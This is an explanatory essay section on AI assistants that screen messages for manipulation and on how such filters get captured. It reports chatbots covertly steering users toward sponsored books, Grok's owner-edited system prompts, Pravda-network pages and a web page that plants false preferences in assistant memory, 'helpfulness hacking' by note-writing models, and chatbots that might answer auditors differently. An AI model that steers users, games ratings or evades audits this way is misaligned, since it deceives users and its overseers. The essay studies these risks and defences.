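An assistant could do more by leaving out false claims and adding important facts that the sender omitted. It would then be editing the message, and the user would have no original to compare with its version. Even plain rewording can change how persuasive a text sounds. *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language* (2024) therefore measures how much persuasive language a model adds or removes when it paraphrases a text, and when it is asked to make the text more or less persuasive.

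Researchers could test summaries by giving one group a persuader's messages, a second group plain summaries, and a third group summaries that correct errors and omissions. They would also need to include honest messages to see whether summaries weaken good arguments as well.

### False alarms and warning fatigue

Of the 28 chatbot messages in each AI Watchdog session, 18 were meant to be honest, and the dog wrongly barked at about four of those. At that rate, it would bark about six times in an entirely honest conversation of the same length. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that people get used to repeated warnings and pay less attention to them.

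A more accurate monitor could stay silent most of the time. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative, and a monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. A user would see about 11 warnings per 1,000 conversations, far fewer than with a notice before every one, but about ten of them would be false.

Warnings can also make people feel too safe. Smith and colleagues worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface that makes it seem fine to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot as long as the warnings are on. Sometimes the best advice is to leave the conversation. Their experiment could not show whether DISARM leads people to end it, because every participant had to send at least seven messages.

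### Private conversations

A monitor has to read every conversation it screens. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of people rated their chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. A company that monitored many users could also learn which of them are easiest to influence, which would be valuable to a persuader. The researchers therefore argue that such tools should run on the user's own device, although their prototype ran on a server.

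The warden simulations suggest this is feasible. Gemma 3 4B, an open model small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, was one of the two models that best balanced stopping manipulators with sparing honest advisers.

### Losing practice

People who rely on an assistant to judge messages may get worse at judging them themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people through three sessions over four weeks. In each session, participants judged whether news items were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

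The chatbot's help raised accuracy by about 21 points. But when people judged new items alone afterwards, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. The decline came almost entirely from people mistaking fake items for real ones.

This may not have been a lasting loss of skill. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by only 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. People may have been tired, or still relying on the chatbot they had just used. The study also had no comparison group that practiced without AI, so it can't show that the chatbot caused the decline. If the danger is real, it should be greatest with advance screening, which leaves people no unwanted messages to practice on.

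### Who pays?

Wachowiak and colleagues spent roughly $700 on their main simulations, or about 4 cents per conversation. That covered the adviser, its target and the warden, if there was one, so a warden alone would cost a few cents per conversation at most.

However, an assistant has to monitor every conversation to catch the rare manipulative one. If monitoring costs 1 cent per conversation and one in 1,000 is manipulative, users pay $10 in computing for each attempt at manipulation, while the persuader pays about 5 cents. Even if the assistant matches the persuader's speed, defense can still cost more than persuasion. Users could reduce this cost by monitoring only conversations with strangers and high-stakes decisions, or by running a small model on a device they already own. If a company provides the assistant for free, it may expect something in return, as the next section discusses.

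### What people can use in 2026

The warden, AI Watchdog and DISARM are research prototypes. The protective products on people's phones mostly look for fraud.

Some AI assistants act before the user does. Google's Call Screen filters calls so that only important ones get through (Božović, 2026, *This feature keeps distracting spam calls away while using Android Auto*). *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Android can also hang up on callers who impersonate a bank.

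Other assistants warn users during a conversation. On Pixel phones in the United States, Google's keyboard can show a "Likely scam" warning while someone is typing a reply (Ubergizmo, 2026, *Your Pixel Phone Can Warn You About Likely Chat Scams*). Google's Scam Detection began on the Pixel 9 and later reached some Samsung phones (Farooqui, 2026, *Galaxy S27 Scam Detection feature may arrive on older phones too*). In October, Google announced that many more Android phones would get it for chat notifications, along with an Enhanced Protection mode for its Messages app that analyzes messages in the cloud (Simons, 2026, *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features*). Apple has introduced a similar system that flags likely scams during calls, texts and emails by analyzing behavior on the device (Mehrotra, 2026, *Your iPhone will soon warn you before you fall for a scam*).

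Advance screening is probably the most widely used of the three designs, because email providers filter spam automatically. More phones now offer comments on live conversations, but people have to turn on Enhanced Protection themselves, and many will keep the default. Phones and email apps also offer AI summaries, mainly to save time.

A campaign's AI that identifies itself and lists selected facts about taxes is not committing fraud, so a scam detector isn't designed to flag it. Phone makers also have little incentive to warn users about a candidate's arguments, because doing so would bring accusations of political bias, while hardly anyone objects to a warning about a fake bank.

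## How a filter comes to serve someone else

People who trust an assistant to screen their messages have no filter against the assistant itself. The assistant has been captured if it starts to serve its owner, a paying third party or an attacker instead of its user.

A popular filter is worth capturing because it lets a persuader reach people without first having to win their attention. Chen and colleagues spent about $2.59 on advertisements and gift cards for each person who wrote to their political chatbot. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, so one conversation with each of them would cost about $3.1 billion at that price. Whoever controls ChatGPT's answers gets those conversations without paying to recruit anyone, because users already come to it for help.

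### Advertisements beside the answer

OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026. By the end of August, the ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, they had reached 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

The advertisements appear below ChatGPT's answers for people on the free and low-cost plans. Software searches for advertisements that fit the conversation, and a language model nominates candidates. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that this system runs separately from the one that writes the replies. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) adds that advertisers bid in an auction weighted by relevance and that OpenAI says the advertisements do not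 influence answers. Microsoft and Google also sell advertisements in their AI products, but Anthropic has promised to keep them out of Claude.

Outside evidence is consistent with OpenAI's account. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, by the search marketing company SE Ranking, found that in 96% of cases the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source. This is weak evidence, because an answer can favor a company without citing its website.

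As long as the separation holds, people can ignore these advertisements as they would banners. But in September, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* explains that someone who clicks an advertisement can then talk with an AI agent that the advertiser sponsors. That person has agreed to a conversation with an AI persuader, which campaigns have found hard to arrange.

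*ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, from Communicate, describes an August 2026 audit with 91 simulated accounts, in which lower-income users were more likely to see advertisements.

### An assistant with favorites

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* tested what happens when the payment does affect the answer. In early 2026, each of 2,012 frequent e-book readers chose a book they expected to receive. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

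Some participants used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. The others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
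| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and hid its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books people named as promoted that really were, counting zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

Listing the sponsored books first made little difference, even in a chatbot. Telling the chatbot to persuade people nearly tripled the share who chose a sponsored book. If this turned nobody away from sponsored books, it redirected half of the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored one.

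The chatbot did this partly by underselling the alternatives. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats about the others or described them flatly. The models picked their own tactics, so this is only a correlation. The chatbot rarely made things up outright, so a fact-checker would have found little to correct.

The warning and labels lowered the rate by 5.7 points, with a margin of error of about 7, so they may have done nothing or removed up to about a third of the effect. Some models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The chatbot that hid its intent could not use some of its methods and persuaded fewer people, but 85% of its users noticed no bias.

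*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier test of 23 models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price when the company deploying them nudged them to.

### Owners who change the instructions

A chatbot's owner can steer it even when no advertiser is involved. Most chatbots follow a system prompt, a set of instructions that users normally don't see, and editing one sentence of it can change the answers everyone gets.

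The best-known cases involve Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users discovered an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and blamed an employee. In May, Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt and started publishing Grok's prompts.

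In July 2025, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler, and xAI deleted the instruction and apologized. The New York Times later compared versions of Grok on 41 political questions. By mid-July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, but to the left on about a third. An owner can therefore shift a chatbot's politics quickly, though not very precisely.

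People noticed these changes because someone got hold of the prompt or because the answers were bizarre. If an owner had told the chatbot to quote one party's economists slightly more often, users would have had little reason to complain. Owners can also shape a model's views in training, which leaves no instruction in the prompt for anyone to find.

### Pages written for machines

Outsiders can influence a chatbot's answers through what they publish online, because many chatbots search the web before they answer. Marketers call getting content into those answers generative engine optimization. *GEOHunter* (2026) studied a commercial network that publishes articles promoting its clients. Baidu's assistant found the articles through the network's accounts on Baidu's own publishing platform, while other assistants mostly found copies on other sites. Blocking the original publisher would therefore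 not have kept the articles out.

The best-known political case is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages, summarizes investigations that found the network had published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read the sites, so the network's main purpose seemed to be getting its material into AI systems. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network in Wikipedia, Community Notes and chatbot answers. A careful reader who checks a claim against other sources (lateral reading) could therefore run into the network again.

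Audits disagree about how well this works.

| Audit | Chatbots or models | Material tested | Answers that repeated or supported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | False claims from the Pravda network | 34% |
| Academic researchers, April 2025 | 4 | 13 questions on Kremlin-linked claims | 5% |
| Demos, July 2026 | 5 | 50 claims from a sanctioned Russian group | 17% |

Gizmodo's *Russia Is Grooming Global AI Models to Cite Propaganda Sources* reports that in tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, chatbots debunked the claims 48% of the time and gave no real answer 18% of the time.

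The academic audit *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticizes NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones meant to evade safeguards, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as disinformation. Of the 416 answers collected for the audit, 34 cited Pravda sites, and only four used those links to support a false claim.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of questions. The academic audit put each question to the chatbots 32 times. The chatbots linked to Pravda in 20 of 160 answers to five questions about very specific claims found only in Pravda stories, in 14 of 160 answers to five questions taken from NewsGuard, and in none of the 96 answers to three questions about widely debunked claims. An auditor can therefore get a high or low figure by changing the mix of questions.

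The researchers conclude that chatbots cite Pravda on topics that reliable sources have hardly covered, known as data voids. They see little sign of successful manipulation. Lawfare replies that some failures come from deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots. Both explanations can be true, because a propagandist can invent a story that no reliable source has had reason to write about. But a chatbot that fails mainly on obscure stories will mislead few people unless something else leads them to ask about those stories.

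Demos, a British think tank, tested chatbots on claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group under American and EU sanctions. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 52% of answers rejected or debunked the claims in some way. Another 31% discussed the topic without telling users about the sanctioned source. OpenAI objected that its model in the test had since been retired and was never the public version of ChatGPT.

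An attacker can also make an assistant leave out information. Many assistants save notes about what their users prefer. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found that a web page can plant a false preference for short answers in these notes, which leads the assistant to omit important warnings. Every sentence in such an answer can be true, so a fact-checker or careful reader would find nothing wrong.

### Governments

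Governments can decide what models may say by regulating them or setting terms for buying them. China's 2023 rules require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Under a 2024 technical standard, a developer's model must, in tests, refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer. These limits on the hit rate and false-alarm rate imply a d′ of at least about 3.3. The state decides which questions the model should refuse. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad in early 2025, journalists found that it would not discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square.

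The United States has used its buying power through a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which directed agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of dogma models must not favor. Vendors that break these terms can lose the contract and be charged for removing their model.

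The American order is much narrower than the Chinese rules because it lets companies sell the public whatever they like. Many users also want a neutral assistant. The risk is that officials decide what counts as neutral, and a company that trains one model for all its customers may change it for everyone to keep the government's business.

Government lists can also protect users. TildeOpen's developers excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from the model's training data. They explained this publicly, so users who distrust the EU's list can choose another model.

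### One company's AI drafts half the notes

AI now also works inside filters that seem to be run by people. Volunteers still rate Community Notes on X, but since September 2025 X has let AI systems write them. The largest of these systems, the Community Writer, was built by the team at SpaceXAI that runs Community Notes. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of those X showed to everyone, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026).

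This has helped with the shortage of notes. The number shown each day rose by 86% in about a year. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested a different AI writer and found that it had a larger share of its notes rated helpful than 85% of human writers did.

Volunteers make the final decision on each note, and a partisan note should fail because it needs approval from both sides. But volunteers can rate only the notes that someone proposes. The Community Writer uses one model to pick promising posts, and in the largest stream of posts, that model passes on only 17%. Versions of Grok then draft notes, and more AI checks discard drafts that volunteers would probably reject. The Community Writer also deletes some notes after as few as three ratings.

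An owner who wanted to protect a politician could therefore leave the voting alone and make the software skip that politician's posts. There is no evidence that SpaceXAI has done this. Human writers could fill such a gap, and they already supplied all the proposed notes for 30% of the posts with a published note. But only AI had proposed notes for 42% of all posts with a published note, so unless more people wrote notes, many would be missing.

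The notes could also get worse without anyone intending it. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) warns of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model trained to win good ratings learns to write notes that sound neutral and well sourced but are wrong. Because these notes would raise the model's ratings, the ratings could not reveal the problem.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter et al., 2026) studies notes that Grok drafts and revises in response to volunteers' suggestions. This feedback made the notes more helpful, especially when someone challenged a draft's main claim. But X showed fewer of these notes than notes written by humans alone or by AI alone, largely because too few people took part.

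### The same mistake for everyone

A widely used model can do damage even if nobody has captured it, because its mistakes, like those of any shared filter, affect all its users at once. If only a few voters have the wrong registration deadline, most of their friends can correct them, but friends who all got the same wrong date from one model won't notice the error by comparing answers.

Shared errors also reduce the value of asking around. Averaging the judgments of n people gives

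d′ of the average = d′ ÷ √(r + (1 − r) ÷ n)

where r is the correlation between their errors. Twenty people with a d′ of 0.66 reach about 3 if their errors are independent. If they have all consulted the same chatbot and r is 0.3, they reach only 1.1, and even a million such people could not get past 1.2.

The same problem affects moderation. If one model drafts a note, checks the draft and advises the volunteers who rate it, a mistake can pass all three stages for the same reason.

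### Why books are easier to sell than opinions

Capturing a filter seems to help sellers much more than it helps political persuaders. In the book experiment, a chatbot with a hidden aim nearly doubled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. In Kalla's experiment, eight weeks of stealth political persuasion moved opinions by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which American voters discussed a policy issue with a language model. Models that conversed naturally had no detectable effect on voters' attitudes, even though many models take strongly partisan positions on particular topics. The researchers could rule out even the smallest shift they had decided in advance would matter. When they told a model to argue for one side, attitudes moved by more than 10 points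 relative to the natural conversations.

An owner who gives a chatbot a mild political slant may therefore gain little. Making it argue openly can persuade people, but the owner will probably be noticed. The New York Times measured Grok's answers and not their effect on users, so it is unknown whether the changes to Grok altered anyone's opinions.

The gap between books and politics probably has several causes, one being that most of the readers did not care much which book they got. About two thirds took a dollar instead of their book when offered the choice, whichever system they had used. If someone likes one book only slightly more than another, a small nudge is enough to reverse the choice, but the same nudge would not change the vote of someone who strongly prefers one party.

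The chatbot also had more control over the book choice. Participants had asked it for recommendations, and it found the books and described each one. Voters seldom ask a chatbot how to vote, and they already know something about both parties from other sources. Finally, the studies measured different things, since a book choice either changes or doesn't, while an opinion can move a few points without affecting a vote.

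If indifference and control explain the gap, capture should work better in elections for obscure offices. A voter who has never heard of the candidates for county judge and asks an assistant to compare them is in much the same position as someone choosing a book. Researchers could test this with invented candidates and an assistant that secretly favors one of them.

Buyers might also resent a chatbot's steering much more if it cost them money on a mortgage rather than on a book priced around $7. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of people who chose to keep their book rather than take a dollar fell by about 5 points among those the chatbot had tried to persuade. That is roughly one in seven of those who had wanted to keep it.

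### Keeping payment away from the answers

The most direct remedy for paid steering is to separate the people who pay from the people who filter. OpenAI does this within one company, so it has to resist its own incentive to merge the two. The book experiment shows that users would be unlikely to notice if the separation failed. Outsiders could look for signs of failure by recording how often ChatGPT recommends a company before and after that company starts to advertise.

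The separation is stronger if only users pay, but a company can later decide to take advertisers' money too. Large AI companies once described advertising in chat as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort", and then introduced it. eyeo also began charging advertisers to let their ads through its ad blocker. People would at least notice if Anthropic openly dropped its promise. Subscriptions also exclude people who can't afford them, and those people already seem to see more advertisements.

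*Just Ask for a Table* found that a short user request for a table sharply reduced recommendations of sponsored products in twelve models. This makes sense if persuasion depends on describing the alternatives badly, because a table covers the same facts about every option. A table would not help if the assistant left out the best option.

### Loyalty and audits

Lawyers and financial advisers often have a legal duty to put their clients first, and legal scholars such as Jack Balkin have proposed similar duties for online companies. A duty of loyalty would cover influence from an owner's political aims as well as from payment. *Remembered as Brief* suggests requiring an assistant to tell users when it shortens an answer or picks an option for them, a part of the duty that would be easy to test.

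Clients can't sue over disloyal advice until they discover it, and users of a captured assistant usually won't discover it. Employees might notice it, or regulators with access to the company's instructions and records. A duty of loyalty therefore needs protection for whistleblowers. The duty does little against a government that orders the disloyalty.

Audits can detect patterns that no single user sees, but rare steering takes many questions to find. If a chatbot steers one answer in 1,000, an auditor who collects 416 answers has a 34% chance of seeing at least one steered answer. Collecting about 3,000 would raise that chance to 95%. But one steered answer looks much like an ordinary mistake, so the auditor would need to find many more of them to show a pattern. A company could also make its chatbot answer auditors differently from ordinary users, or change the model the following week.

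If an audit misses something, probably only another auditor will notice. In the dispute over the Pravda network, for example, academic researchers reused some of NewsGuard's questions, and readers can see why the results differ. Published system prompts help too, though outsiders can't be sure a company is using the prompt it published.

### Competing filters and models people can run

People can compare answers from assistants owned by different companies. This works well against bias toward an owner's views, since rival owners rarely want the same thing and each has a reason to expose the others. For the same reason, a system that monitors an assistant for manipulation should come from a different company than the assistant.

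Competition helps less if every assistant has the same weakness. In the Demos audit, all five models cited the sanctioned group favorably. In the book experiment, the five models were about equally persuasive once the researchers told them to promote sponsored books, so switching models doesn't protect shoppers if every shop gives its chatbot the same instructions. When several assistants make the same error, their agreement makes it look well confirmed. Journalists or experts who know the subject from other sources are the most likely to notice.

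An open model running on a user's own computer has no advertiser behind it, and nobody can change its instructions remotely. It still has whatever slant its developers or their government gave it in training, and it can still read planted pages if it searches the web. Researchers can examine it thoroughly because it doesn't change between tests, and they can publish a corrected version. But users have to hear about the problem and install the new version themselves, whereas a company can fix its chatbot for all users overnight.
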